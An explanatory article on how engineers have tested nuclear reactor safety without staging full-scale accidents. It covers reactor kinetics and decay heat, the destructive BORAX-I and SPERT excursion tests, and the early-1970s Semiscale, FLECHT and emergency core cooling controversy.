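# Testing nuclear reactor safety without causing a full-scale accident

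## Why a reactor accident cannot simply be tried out

Nuclear reactor safety testing uses experiments and calculations to try to find out how a reactor would behave in an accident. A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and in most designs pumped water carries that heat away to produce steam for a turbine. Engineers worry most about two kinds of failure. The power can rise faster than the plant can handle, or the fuel can lose its cooling and overheat, which can happen even after the reactor has shut down. Either way, the fuel may melt and release the radioactive material inside it. Before they license a plant, regulators want evidence that its safety systems would prevent this, but they cannot get it by wrecking a full-size plant.

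### The chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits (about four times in five in an ordinary water-cooled reactor) into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases two or three fast neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material of light atoms such as water or graphite that slows neutrons by collision. *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) gives the life cycle of a neutron in such a reactor as about a ten-thousandth of a second.

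Everything then turns on the multiplication factor, k: the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the chain reaction holds steady and the reactor is "critical", which sounds alarming but is just its normal working state. Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far the reactor is from that state:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative, and even very small departures from zero matter. In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for reactor staff, k is 1.002, and 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations. At a ten-thousandth of a second each, those 50 generations take 5 milliseconds. Over a full second, the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of several hundred million. Nobody could run a reactor if all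 neutrons appeared at the moment of fission.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed neutrons, emitted only after certain fission products, such as bromine-87, undergo radioactive decay. The half-lives range from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute, long enough for this small share of neutrons to raise the average neutron generation time from a ten-thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth of a second. As long as the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going, their delay limits how fast the power can rise.

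Engineers express the speed of a power change as the reactor period, T, the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7):

P(t) = P₀ e^(t/T)

A short period means a fast rise. For a small, constant positive reactivity, the period is roughly

T = (β − ρ) / (λρ)

where β is the delayed share of the neutrons and λ is the average rate at which their parent nuclei decay, about 0.1 per second while power is rising. The U.S. Department of Energy works this out for k = 1.0025 and β = 0.0070 and gets a period of 18 seconds. An operator can deal with that.

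As ρ approaches β, though, the top of the fraction approaches zero. At ρ = β the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the neutrons released at the instant of fission can sustain the chain reaction by themselves, so the delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power. Reactor physicists call this amount of reactivity one dollar and divide it into cents. In an example from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training material, a reactor receives 1.71 dollars of reactivity and has a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second. Its period is 0.005 seconds, and its power would multiply by nearly 500 million in a tenth of a second. That calculation leaves out delayed neutrons, which exaggerates the rise. Subtracting their 0.7 percent from the reactivity lengthens the period to about 0.012 seconds, and the power would still multiply about 4,000 times in a tenth of a second.

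The reactor period shortens smoothly as reactivity passes through prompt criticality, so prompt criticality is a convenient marker rather than a sharp threshold. A reactor that only comes close to it is already likely to suffer damage. A fast, uncontrolled rise in power is called a power excursion. The normal emergency response is a scram, a rapid shutdown in which neutron-absorbing rods enter the core. But power in a prompt-critical reactor rises out of control far faster than the rods can move, so something already inside the core has to act first.

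### Feedback from hot fuel and from steam

As a reactor heats up, its reactivity changes, an effect called feedback. The quickest feedback comes from the fuel. Most of the uranium in ordinary fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of certain energies, usually without splitting. When the fuel gets hotter, its nuclei vibrate faster and can absorb neutrons over a wider range of energies, so more neutrons are lost and reactivity falls. This happens at once because fission heats the fuel directly, whereas heat takes seconds to reach the surrounding water. Operators can deliberately make TRIGA research reactors prompt critical in short pulses because the special fuel brings the power back down by itself.

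Steam also affects reactor power, in a direction that depends on the design. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when cooling water turns to steam. In most water-cooled reactors the water is also the moderator, and designers deliberately use somewhat less of it than would give the highest k. Boiling reduces the amount of moderator further, so the void coefficient is negative and the power falls. The Soviet RBMK, the type built at Chernobyl, has graphite as its moderator. Boiling leaves the graphite in place and mainly reduces the absorption of neutrons by water. The RBMK's void coefficient was therefore positive, and a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further. Reducing that coefficient was one of the aims of the modifications after the 1986 accident, according to *Nuclear Reactors*, a book chapter on the Chernobyl plant.

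Whether a core survives depends on more than the sign of its feedback. The fuel absorbs energy before the feedback stops the power rise. Heat flow and boiling within fractions of a second determine how much energy it absorbs and whether it then cracks, melts or sprays into the water. Bays and colleagues describe reactor feedback as three-dimensional, non-linear and sensitive to initial conditions. Theorists in the 1950s could calculate much of this, but they had little to check their calculations against.

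### Heat that goes on after shutdown

Suppose the rods go in and the chain reaction stops. The fission products are still radioactive, and their decay still heats the fuel. This decay heat amounts to roughly 7 percent of the previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, by the figures in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. (Bays and colleagues give "as much as 6%" for the start. The exact share depends on how hard and how long the reactor has been running.)

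A reactor that produced 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown and about 10 megawatts a day later. Ten megawatts will boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour, and a large power reactor produces about three times as much heat. Decay heat falls very slowly after the first day, so operators keep used fuel under water for years. They cannot turn this heat off, so even a reactor that has shut down perfectly will melt its fuel if the cooling fails for long enough.

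### What happens when a large pipe breaks

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break in the cooling circuit lets the water escape. The classic case is in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, where the cooling water is at around 300°C and stays liquid only because the circuit holds it at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. *Current State of Research on Pressurized Water Reactor Safety* (IRSN, 2017), from the French nuclear safety institute, describes the accident. French designers assume that one of the main pipes breaks completely and its two ends pull apart, so that water pours out of both.

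The pressure collapses first. A decompression wave of 50 to 80 bar travels through the circuit at about 1,000 metres a second and reaches the reactor vessel from one side only, so it loads the structures inside unevenly. If they deform, the control rods may jam and the cooling channels may close. Much of the water flashes to steam and escapes through the break. The chain reaction stops because the rods drop and the moderator has gone, but the fuel still gives off decay heat and is now surrounded by steam, which cools it poorly.

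Emergency core cooling then has to replace the lost water. Once the pressure in the circuit has fallen far enough, tanks of water under gas pressure empty into it, and pumps then add more. The water first refills the bottom of the vessel, and the fuel keeps getting hotter until the water reaches it. Reflooding begins when the water level rises into the core. The flow is unsteady at first, and the rods are so hot that a film of steam keeps the liquid off their surface. Fast-rising steam carries droplets that cool the parts of the rods still above the water. Only after a while does the surface become cool enough for liquid to touch it again, which engineers call rewetting.

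So besides having plenty of water, the emergency system must get it into the vessel against the escaping steam, without losing it through the same break, and before the fuel loses its shape. It must then keep supplying water for as long as the decay heat has to be removed.

The deadline comes largely from the cladding, the thin metal tubes that enclose the fuel. In water-cooled reactors manufacturers make it from alloys of zirconium, which absorbs few neutrons and behaves well in normal operation. In hot steam it burns, in effect:

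Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂ + heat

The reaction speeds up with temperature and gives off heat, so beyond some point the cladding helps to heat itself. The cladding also becomes brittle and can break when cold water hits it. The hydrogen can explode if it collects in the building. This is why the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the tubes reach, became the main measure of success in cooling tests.

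### Too harmful to stage, too rare to wait for

A large pipe break is a design-basis accident, which means that a plant must be shown to withstand it in order to be licensed. The emergency cooling is there to handle such a break. If the cooling also fails and the fuel is badly damaged or melts, the event becomes a severe accident, which is beyond the design basis. According to IRSN, designers took core melt into account from the start in new models such as the European Pressurised Reactor, but not in the reactors that entered service in the twentieth century, which received improvements later.

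Staging either accident at full size would mean sacrificing a power station, and perhaps the land around it if the safety systems failed. Once molten fuel has got through the reactor vessel, the containment building may also fail and release radioactive material. Engineers would also learn little from a single test, because breaks vary in size and location, fuel ages, and the reactor may be at full power or half drained for maintenance. A plant that withstood one break might not withstand another, and the first test would leave the plant too damaged to use for a second.

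Engineers cannot rely on waiting for real accidents either. IRSN's *Serious accidents involving water reactors for producing electricity* (2008) puts the probability of core melt on the order of one in 100,000 per reactor per year. That figure is an estimate, and the world's reactors would have to run for an impractically long time to confirm a rate so low. Engineers have learned a lot from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, but accidents make poor experiments because nobody chooses the starting conditions or puts instruments in the right places. IRSN notes the resulting gaps in the data.

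Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had to license the first commercial plants without knowing, for example, how well steel would last in a reactor or how hot metals would react with water. In 1956 it received an application for an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Its outside experts reported that they had too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public, but the Commission granted a construction permit anyway. The chairman of those experts told Congress that year that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

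### The substitutes

Much of the later evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one process or component. To learn how fast cladding oxidises, for instance, researchers hang a sample from a balance inside an oven, pass steam over it, and record how its weight increases at each temperature. They can vary one condition at a time and measure it precisely, but they can't see how the cladding oxidises when the fuel is also swelling, the steam is running short and the neighbouring rods are radiating heat.

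Studying how the main parts of a reactor system interact in an accident requires an integral test. In IRSN's example, a bundle of 20 fuel rods is heated by fission inside the French test reactor PHEBUS while steam flows past. The processes happen together, but the measurements are coarser, covering some local temperatures, the flow of steam and the total amount of hydrogen. If the result is wrong, it may be hard to tell which process was responsible. IRSN estimates that research using a nuclear reactor takes about ten years to yield results fit for a safety assessment.

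Results from separate-effects tests and integral tests do not carry over directly to a power station, because the test apparatus is nearly always smaller and simpler, and nobody can repeat the same test at full size to measure the effect of those differences. Researchers therefore use a system code, a computer program that calculates flow, pressure and temperature throughout a reactor during an accident. They use separate-effects tests to write the physical laws into the code, then check its predictions against integral tests and the incomplete data from real accidents such as Three Mile Island before applying it to the full-size plant. Much of the debate about reactor safety is about this last step.

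Besides these core tests and codes, engineers have used several substitutes for a full-scale accident. They have deliberately destroyed small reactors to study power excursions. They have built scaled-down cooling circuits, most with electric heaters in place of fuel and one with a working reactor, and drained them through artificial breaks. They have melted small quantities of fuel, and switched off the cooling pumps of complete plants under conditions they expected to be safe. For accidents they could not stage, they have calculated probabilities from rates of equipment failure and human error, and compared these with the record of operating reactors. The small reactors came first because the accident people feared most in the early 1950s was a runaway chain reaction, and engineers could accept losing a small reactor in a desert.

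## Small reactors destroyed on purpose, from BORAX to SPERT

In the early 1950s most reactor engineers expected steam bubbles in a water-cooled core to make it behave erratically and perhaps overheat. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought boiling would slow the chain reaction until it died out. According to *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history, he came to this view after observing an accidental control-rod withdrawal at a very low-power reactor in Chicago. In 1953 Argonne built a small reactor in the Idaho desert, BORAX-I (Boiling Water Reactor Experiment), to test the idea. The plan was to give it sudden doses of reactivity to find out whether a water-moderated reactor would shut itself down, and how large a dose it could take before this no longer protected it.

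### How boiling stops the rise

The core of BORAX-I was a set of flat fuel plates standing in an open tank of water. Each plate was about 1.5 millimetres thick, with a uranium-aluminium alloy inside and pure aluminium outside. For a typical run, the experimenters brought the chain reaction to a steady state at about one watt. Springs then shot one control rod downwards out of the core, and the power rose rapidly. A timer dropped the other rods in some seconds later, long after the power surge had ended.

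Dietrich, in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, describes how steam limited the power. Fission heats the fuel plates first, and their surfaces must get well above the boiling point before they make much steam. The steam then pushes water out of the narrow channels between the plates. Because the water is the moderator, losing it lowers the reactivity and then the power. In BORAX-I, each 1 percent of the core's water that turned to steam lowered the reactivity by about 0.0027, so 15 percent would have cancelled even the 0.04 that the experimenters added in the final test. Boiling usually made far more steam than was needed to cancel the added reactivity, so the power collapsed. After a few swings, it settled between 1 and 10 megawatts, with just enough steam in the channels to offset the reactivity added by removing the rod.

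Some algebra shows why the speed of the rise matters so much. Beyond prompt criticality the reactor period is roughly

T ≈ ℓ / (ρ − β)

where ℓ is the average lifetime of a neutron, about 65 millionths of a second in BORAX-I. To stop the rise, the heating and boiling have to cancel ρ − β, which equals ℓ/T. A power that climbs exponentially to a peak P releases an energy of about PT on the way. If each unit of energy removes the same amount of reactivity, b, then

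bPT ≈ ℓ/T, and so P ≈ ℓ / (bT²)

By this estimate, halving the period doubles the energy released before the peak and quadruples the peak power. Later measurements gave an exponent of 1.72 instead of 2, so halving the period raised the peak power about 3.3 times. The formula applies to a core that stays intact.

### BORAX-I and the morning of 22 July 1954

In the 1953 runs the water was mostly at its boiling point. The experimenters shortened the period step by step to 5 milliseconds. In that run the reactor threw water nine metres into the air, and the pressure bent the fuel plates, which jammed the control rods. The experimenters straightened the plates, but the metal was now weak. The plates had stayed far below their melting point, however, and the power had limited itself every time.

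In 1954 the experimenters used cold water, a harder case because the plates must give up more heat to make the same amount of steam. These runs went no shorter than about 13 milliseconds. By then Argonne had a better reactor on the way, and Untermyer wanted to show that a boiling reactor could be pushed too far. The proposal was to end BORAX-I with a single very short excursion.

The plan needed the agreement of the Atomic Energy Commission. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, told the Commission's headquarters that the worst imaginable outcome was losing use of the site for a few weeks during decontamination. He argued that scientists could only speculate about the effects of accidents until they began to measure them. The Commission's outside safety advisers also discussed the plan, and the parties settled on a reactor period just short enough to begin melting the fuel. The team used what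 Dietrich calls "very meager" data on cold-water excursions to predict that the test would release 80 megajoules and melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates.

The experimenters wanted a light north-east wind to carry any debris over empty desert. On 21 July the wind blew the wrong way, so the meteorologist called off the test and the official guests went home. By the next morning, according to Idaho National Laboratory, people were discussing adding dynamite in case the reactor fizzled in front of the visitors.

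At 8:20 a.m. the rod shot out and the power rose with a period of 2.6 milliseconds. A dark column of debris went up about 25 metres, whereas earlier runs had produced silvery steam. Zinn shouted to Harold Lichtenberger, the physicist at the controls, to put the rods back in. Lichtenberger doubted that this would help because one of them was "flying through the air".

The excursion released about 135 megajoules and melted most of the core. The explosion burst the steel tank and threw the one-tonne control-rod mechanism nine metres up. It also drove the diaphragm of a pressure gauge against its stop hard enough to dent the metal, and an engineer calculated from the dent that the pressure had reached at least 400 bar and probably more than 700. Fuel fragments landed up to 90 metres away. At the control trailer, half a mile away, the radiation fell to a harmless level within minutes. About two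 hours later the wind reversed, and that afternoon a monitoring station elsewhere on the site recorded five times the normal background radiation.

The team's predictions of the energy and plate temperatures were considerably too low, which Dietrich attributed to the uncertainty of extrapolating from so few data. The milder runs of 1954 were a fair guide to the peak power. Extrapolating their curve gives 14 gigawatts, and the measured value was between 13 and 20. Dietrich could also fit the energy onto the same line as the earlier results, but only after a somewhat arbitrary correction.

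Only the surface of a plate makes steam, but too much of the heat was in the middle. In a 15- or 20-millisecond excursion, the middle of a plate is a few percent hotter than its surface, whereas at 2.6 milliseconds the temperature rise in the middle is more than twice that at the surface. Only about a fifth of the energy had been released when the last surface thermometer failed, and Dietrich calculated that the metal beneath it was already starting to melt. There was no earlier experience to compare the explosion with. Dietrich thought that steam alone could have caused it but could not rule out a chemical reaction between aluminium and water.

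### SPERT and the gap between 8 and 2.6 milliseconds

The Commission soon wanted more tests of this kind because it hoped to put reactors on university campuses and needed to know how much reactivity it could safely let graduate students control. It gave the job to Phillips Petroleum, whose programme, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT), started its first reactor in June 1955. The plan included destructive tests from the beginning, but for seven years the programme ran only milder ones.

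By 1962 those tests had covered plate-type cores down to a period of about 8 milliseconds, where the heat slightly distorted the plates. BORAX-I had blown up at a period of 2.6 milliseconds, and hardly anyone had explored the range between the two. In 10 milliseconds, power grows by a factor of about 3.5 (e^1.25) at the 8-millisecond period and about 47 (e^3.85) at the 2.6-millisecond period.

In *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report*, Spano and Miller argued for testing in the untested range. A single explosion, measured with 1954 instruments, had produced mostly qualitative information. The untested range might contain a threshold, such as a melting point or the pressure at which metal fails, and another single explosion would probably miss it as the first had. They proposed proceeding in small steps, inspecting the core and replacing plates where necessary after each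 one.

The core had 270 aluminium-clad plates. Its period in milliseconds was about 8.2 divided by the number of dollars of reactivity above the first, so 2 dollars gave about 8 milliseconds and 3.55 dollars gave 3.2. According to *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964), the plates began to warp permanently at a period of 7 milliseconds. At shorter periods they rippled, because the hot fuel expanded inside a cooler frame, and some bulged far enough to close the water channel next to them. Melting began at 5.0 milliseconds and affected about 0.5 percent of the plate area. At 4.6 milliseconds it affected about 2 percent and fused neighbouring plates together. Despite the melting, the pressure in the water never exceeded about 0.6 bar, which fit the trend from the gentler runs.

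Grund and Norton (1963), in *SPERT I Low-Enrichment Oxide Core Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report*, record that violent effects were expected to begin at a reactor period near 2 milliseconds, when the aluminium would start to vaporise. The team accepted that the threshold might be anywhere below 4.6 milliseconds. They prepared the next test as if it would end in an explosion, although none of their curves indicated one.

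After waiting two weeks for suitable weather, the SPERT team ran the test on 5 November 1962. They had predicted a peak power of 2.3 gigawatts and an energy release of 33 megajoules. They measured 2.3 gigawatts and 31 megajoules, about the energy in a litre of petrol, at a period of 3.2 milliseconds. Boiling then shut the reactor down as predicted, and within 15 milliseconds the power was below 5 percent of its peak.

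The pressure beside the core then rose from nothing to nearly 200 bar in less than a third of a millisecond. The explosion demolished the core, bulged the tank and sent a plume of water about 25 metres up.

### Why the mild tests could not predict the explosion

The likely cause is a steam explosion, in which very hot metal and water mix so thoroughly that the water turns to steam almost at once. In Miller and colleagues' reconstruction, based on damage from the earlier runs, the plates warp within milliseconds and trap pockets of water between them. The metal around these pockets melts, and a little of the water overheats and flashes to steam. The steam breaks up the soft plates and throws hot fragments into more water, making more steam. Foundry workers knew of a similar effect when molten aluminium spills onto a thin layer of water.

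Chemical reactions seem to have played a minor part. The SPERT Project's *Quarterly Technical Report* (1963) estimates, from the aluminium oxide in the debris, that the metal's reaction with water added about 3.5 megajoules. Experiments elsewhere suggested that this reaction is too slow to start such an explosion unless something else has already broken the metal into fine pieces. This evidence is all indirect, because the blast destroyed most of the instruments near the core.

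The curve from the milder tests predicted quite well the pressure of the first steam as it formed on the plates. At a period of 3.2 milliseconds, that pressure reached 2.4 bar, slightly more than expected. Extending the curve suggested that pressure would cause no damage until the period fell below about 2 milliseconds. But the explosion came from a different process, which requires a large area of molten metal, trapped water and a jolt to mix them. This process adds no pressure until those conditions exist, so more precise measurements at 5 or 6 milliseconds would not have helped. Miller and colleagues call the explosion "qualitatively absent" from all the earlier tests. If anything, the two runs with limited melting were falsely reassuring, because melting was the obvious hazard and had twice proved harmless.

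In the 1954 BORAX-I test, the explosion and the power peak had come so close together that nobody could tell whether the self-shutdown had failed. The 15-millisecond delay at SPERT made it clear that the shutdown had worked there, but the core was lost anyway because the energy already in the plates was enough to destroy them. Miller and colleagues thought the same process might help to explain the 1961 accident at SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho that also had aluminium plates. The shutdown itself might fail after a sudden addition of more than about 6 dollars of reactivity, because steam in the SPERT core could cancel at most 6 to 7 dollars.

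### Fuel that limits its own power

Aluminium plates suit research reactors, but power stations mostly use uranium oxide pellets in metal tubes. SPERT therefore next tested a core of about 600 oxide rods clad in stainless steel. Most of the uranium in the rods was uranium-238, so feedback from the hot fuel itself, known as the Doppler effect, could limit the power before the water boiled.

In *Reactor excursion behavior*, a paper for a 1964 United Nations conference, Nyer, Bright and McWhorter report two tests in the range where the team expected damage. The table lists them alongside the plate cores.

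| Core | Period (ms) | Peak power (GW) | Energy (MJ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BORAX-I, plates | 2.6 | 13–20 | 135 | Most of the core melted; explosion |
| SPERT, plates | 5.0 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.5% of plate area melted |
| SPERT, plates | 4.6 | 1.3 | 19 | About 2% of plate area melted |
| SPERT, plates | 3.2 | 2.3 | 31 | Steam explosion after shutdown |
| SPERT, oxide rods | 2.2 | 17 | 155 | Two rods burst |
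| SPERT, oxide rods | 1.6 | 35 | 155 | Two rods burst |

The oxide core reached 15 times the peak power of the plate core that exploded and released five times the energy, yet it remained largely intact. Uranium oxide melts at around 2,800°C and aluminium at 660°C, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Two rods burst and released hot oxide powder into the water. The powder made steam, which helped shut the reactor down, but less than 1 percent of the heat in those rods turned into mechanical energy. Calculations based on the Doppler effect matched the measured power until the rods broke.

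This was good news for power reactors, but only two rods had broken, which did not show what would happen if rods broke throughout a core. Nyer and colleagues say that no data existed on whether oxide cores have their own explosive threshold at still shorter periods.

### Space reactors, and then single rods

Some thresholds are known before a test. SNAPTRAN-3 tested a small reactor for use in space, whose fuel contained zirconium hydride. The designers knew the temperature above which this material gives off its hydrogen. The excursion burst the vessel, ruptured every fuel rod and turned about half the fuel to powder. Nyer and colleagues reported that these results agreed well with the analysis done beforehand. Unlike with SPERT's plate core, somebody had identified the process in advance and could include it in the calculation.

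In January 1965 American engineers also blew up a graphite rocket reactor in Nevada, in a test called KIWI-TNT. They modified its control drums to turn far faster than normal, to study the worst that a launch accident might cause. Like SNAPTRAN, the test provided information mainly about its own kind of reactor.

Meanwhile, the SPERT results had made destroying whole cores look less necessary. The explosion had probably started in the central fuel assembly, where no more than four plates stood side by side, and came after the chain reaction had died down. Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers could study the trigger with a few plates, perhaps without nuclear heating.

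Later work mostly took this route, using pulse reactors, whose sturdy cores survive repeated excursions while a test rod sealed in a capsule or a water loop takes the damage. Examples include TREAT in Idaho, which has a graphite core that loses reactivity as it heats up, Japan's TRIGA-type NSRR, and CABRI in France. These reactors can test fuel that has spent years in a power station, which BORAX and SPERT never did. In 1993 a heavily used rod in CABRI failed after its fuel had absorbed only about 30 calories per gram, whereas fresh rods in NSRR had generally withstood more than 200. Years of service make the cladding more brittle and cause gas to build up in the fuel. Destroying a core of fresh fuel would not have revealed this weakness, although a test on a single rod cannot show how damage spreads through a core.

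### From a cold, new core to a power reactor

Nyer and colleagues concluded that good design could make a runaway chain reaction a secondary concern in many power reactors. The tests support this best for oxide-fuelled, water-moderated reactors. They confirmed that the shutdown effects are strong and that fairly simple equations describe them. Small cores also allowed researchers to repeat the experiment in a way that would be impossible with a power station, and the SPERT plate core went through 54 excursions. In later tests, higher pressure, temperature and water flow did not noticeably weaken the self-limitation.

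The same paper describes the limits of these tests. The excursions began at very low power with cool fuel, and none began under the operating conditions of a power station. The oxide rods were almost new and of a lower grade than commercial fuel. The test cores were also small. Power rises and falls together throughout a small core, but a large core can behave like several reactors side by side. In special experiments at the Dresden power station in Illinois, two distant regions of the core took several minutes to reach a common period, so an excursion could start and finish in one corner.

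A power reactor also holds 20 to 30 dollars of spare reactivity when its fuel is new, far more than any of these tests added. Self-limitation will not protect the reactor if all of that is added at once. The safety case therefore depends on limiting how much reactivity any one rod can add and how fast the rod can be removed. There were no experimental data for additions faster than about 25 dollars a second. No one had tested a core with a positive void coefficient either, such as the RBMK's, which would lack the protection found at BORAX.

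Finally, these cores had almost no decay heat. After the 1962 explosion, the SPERT crew pumped all the water out of the tank by remote control so that the chain reaction could not restart. People were standing over the wreckage four hours after the test. If the fuel had come from a power station, draining the tank would have melted what was left of it.

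## Small-scale cooling tests and the dispute over emergency core cooling

While the Idaho excursion tests were easing fears of a runaway chain reaction, American utilities were ordering much larger reactors. Until then the Atomic Energy Commission had relied on the containment building, the strong sealed structure around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material whatever went wrong inside. By the late 1960s the commission could no longer rely on this, and the case for reactor safety came to depend on emergency core cooling, which nobody had tested in a reactor.

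### From containment to emergency cooling

Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, dates the change in thinking about containment to 1966. In the small early plants, experts were confident that the containment would survive even if the core melted through the reactor vessel. The new plants produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor, or meet water and cause a steam explosion that would burst the building.

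That summer the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the Commission's outside experts, asked the designers of two proposed plants how they would cope with a melted core. General Electric had no technical answer. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel but did not consider it proven. Both companies were relying on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. The committee approved the plants after the companies agreed to strengthen the emergency cooling systems.

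The committee also drafted a letter of warning, but the Commission asked it to hold the letter back. The Commission set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with half of its twelve members from industry. The task force's report of October 1967 was the first official public admission that an accident might breach the containment. In it, the task force also endorsed existing emergency cooling systems, based on small laboratory experiments. Ergen and a minority of the members thought that many of these conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". The Commission's own regulatory staff, who had to decide on licences, thought the test data inadequate.

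Better data were supposed to come from LOFT, a small working reactor in Idaho that engineers would drain through an artificial break. In 1967, the first test with a nuclear core was planned for 1971, but it took place in December 1978. Until then, the evidence came from electrically heated models.

### Semiscale

In a pressurised water reactor, emergency water enters through the inlet pipes near the top of the vessel. It has to fall through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, before it can rise into the core from below. If an inlet pipe breaks, steam from the core rushes up the downcomer towards the break, and the water has to fall against this flow.

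Semiscale was a rig built to prepare for LOFT. Its electrically heated core was nine inches (23 centimetres) long, compared with 12 feet (3.7 metres) in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four. The Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which ran the rig for the Commission, carried out four tests in November and December 1970. It heated the core, opened a break, let the hot water blow out, and then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it left through the break without reaching the core. The company reported in February 1971 that the tests showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

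The underlying effect is familiar to engineers. Rising steam drags on falling water, and above a certain steam velocity no water gets down at all. A widely used formula, due to the engineer Graham Wallis, puts that velocity at

v = C √( gD(ρ_w − ρ_s) / ρ_s )

where D is a measure of the width of the gap, ρ_w and ρ_s are the densities of water and steam, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and C is a constant found by experiment. If this is right, a gap ten times as wide can carry steam about three times as fast before it shuts the water out, so a power reactor would do better than a small model. But Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues (1974), in *ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry*, found that the formula worked only for one gap at a time. When they blew air up through transparent models with gaps between 12 and 40 millimetres wide, the results fell on a single line only after they had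 removed D from the equation. Without D, the wider gap brings no advantage. The small models could not tell engineers which version to use for a vessel several metres across.

### A design flaw or a faulty model

Critics took the Semiscale result as evidence that emergency cooling might fail in a real plant. The steam would be present in any pressurised water reactor with a broken inlet pipe, and the computer programs the industry used to design its cooling systems had not predicted the result. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that the water would reach a real core, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

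The Commission replied that the rig did not accurately represent a power reactor. The rig had only one loop, so the water had few paths other than out through the break. Its small size also exaggerated the effect of hot metal. A gap of width s between two walls has a wall area of 2/s per unit volume, so a gap one-tenth as wide exposes each litre of water to ten times as much hot wall. Hanson and colleagues give roughly this factor for the Semiscale downcomer compared with a power reactor's. The walls boiled some of the incoming water, and the extra steam held back the rest.

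Later Semiscale tests gave each side some support. The single-loop rig had expelled even water injected directly into the bottom of the vessel. In a rebuilt rig with one and a half loops, water injected there stayed in the vessel, which suggests that the first design had increased the loss. Yet when Hanson and colleagues injected water through the inlet pipe of the rebuilt rig, little of it entered the downcomer until the vessel had finished emptying. It is therefore probable that the bypassing of the core was a real effect and that the 90 percent figure was specific to the rig. Engineers could not determine how much water a power reactor would lose until years later, when they used a full-size vessel.

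### The FLECHT reflooding tests

Water that reached the core still had to cool the rods quickly enough. A series of tests called Full Length Emergency Cooling Heat Transfer (FLECHT) examined this cooling using bundles of electrically heated rods as long as those in a power station. The experimenters heated the rods to a chosen temperature, fed in water from below or sprayed it from above, and measured how much hotter the rods became before the water cooled them. An official traced the programme to a 1967 request from the regulatory staff, according to the minutes of the ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971).

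FLECHT's full-length rods removed one obvious fault of Semiscale, but the tests had others. The experimenters set the rate at which water entered the bundle. In an accident, only the weight of the water in the downcomer would push water up into the core, against the pressure of the steam produced there. The tests could therefore measure how well a given flow cooled the rods, but not what the flow would be in an accident. Most of the rods also had stainless steel cladding, which does not generate heat by reacting with steam as zirconium does.

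The steel rods also did not swell and block the channels between them, as zirconium tubes might. Industry experiments had indicated that the zirconium tubes would swell by no more than 60 percent, but researchers at Oak Ridge reported in early 1971 that the swelling might exceed 100 percent. By that autumn, some regulatory staff were also questioning the heat-transfer tests.

Leyse (2018), in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, also objects that the Commission paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own cooling systems. This gave outsiders a reason to check the results, but it does not show that the results were wrong. Some faults in the tests even made cooling look worse than it was. Morris Rosen, one of the more sceptical members of the regulatory staff, thought the spray tests would have given better results with steam around the rods instead of air.

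### The interim criteria of June 1971

The Commission tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet while a staff task force studied them. The researchers had already dismantled the rig to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve people working on these supporting tests were about to lose their jobs.

The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971. The next day, Rosen told an ACRS subcommittee that the computer programs relied on gross assumptions, and that a number of people who knew them well did not believe their results. He still thought it an acceptable risk to keep the plants running until the LOFT results came in.

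On 19 June, before its task force had finished, the Commission announced interim criteria. Calculations for every plant had to show that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and cool down before it became brittle, and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The calculations had to assume that all emergency water injected while the vessel was still emptying, between a quarter and a third of the supply, would be lost. A few plants would have to reduce power to comply, by 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida.

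Walker attributes the haste mainly to politics. More than fifty plant applications were under review, parts of the country were short of electricity, and a congressional hearing on licensing was to open three days later.

The argument continued despite the criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, had begun to contest a licence in Massachusetts. In July it published a report concluding that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in a major accident and calling for a halt to new operating licences. UCS presented no new experiments, but argued that the Commission had approved a whole generation of plants before establishing that a vital safety system worked. In a second report, in October, the group objected that the 2,300°F limit was too high, that the computer programs were inadequate, and that the criteria assumed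 the rods would keep their shape.

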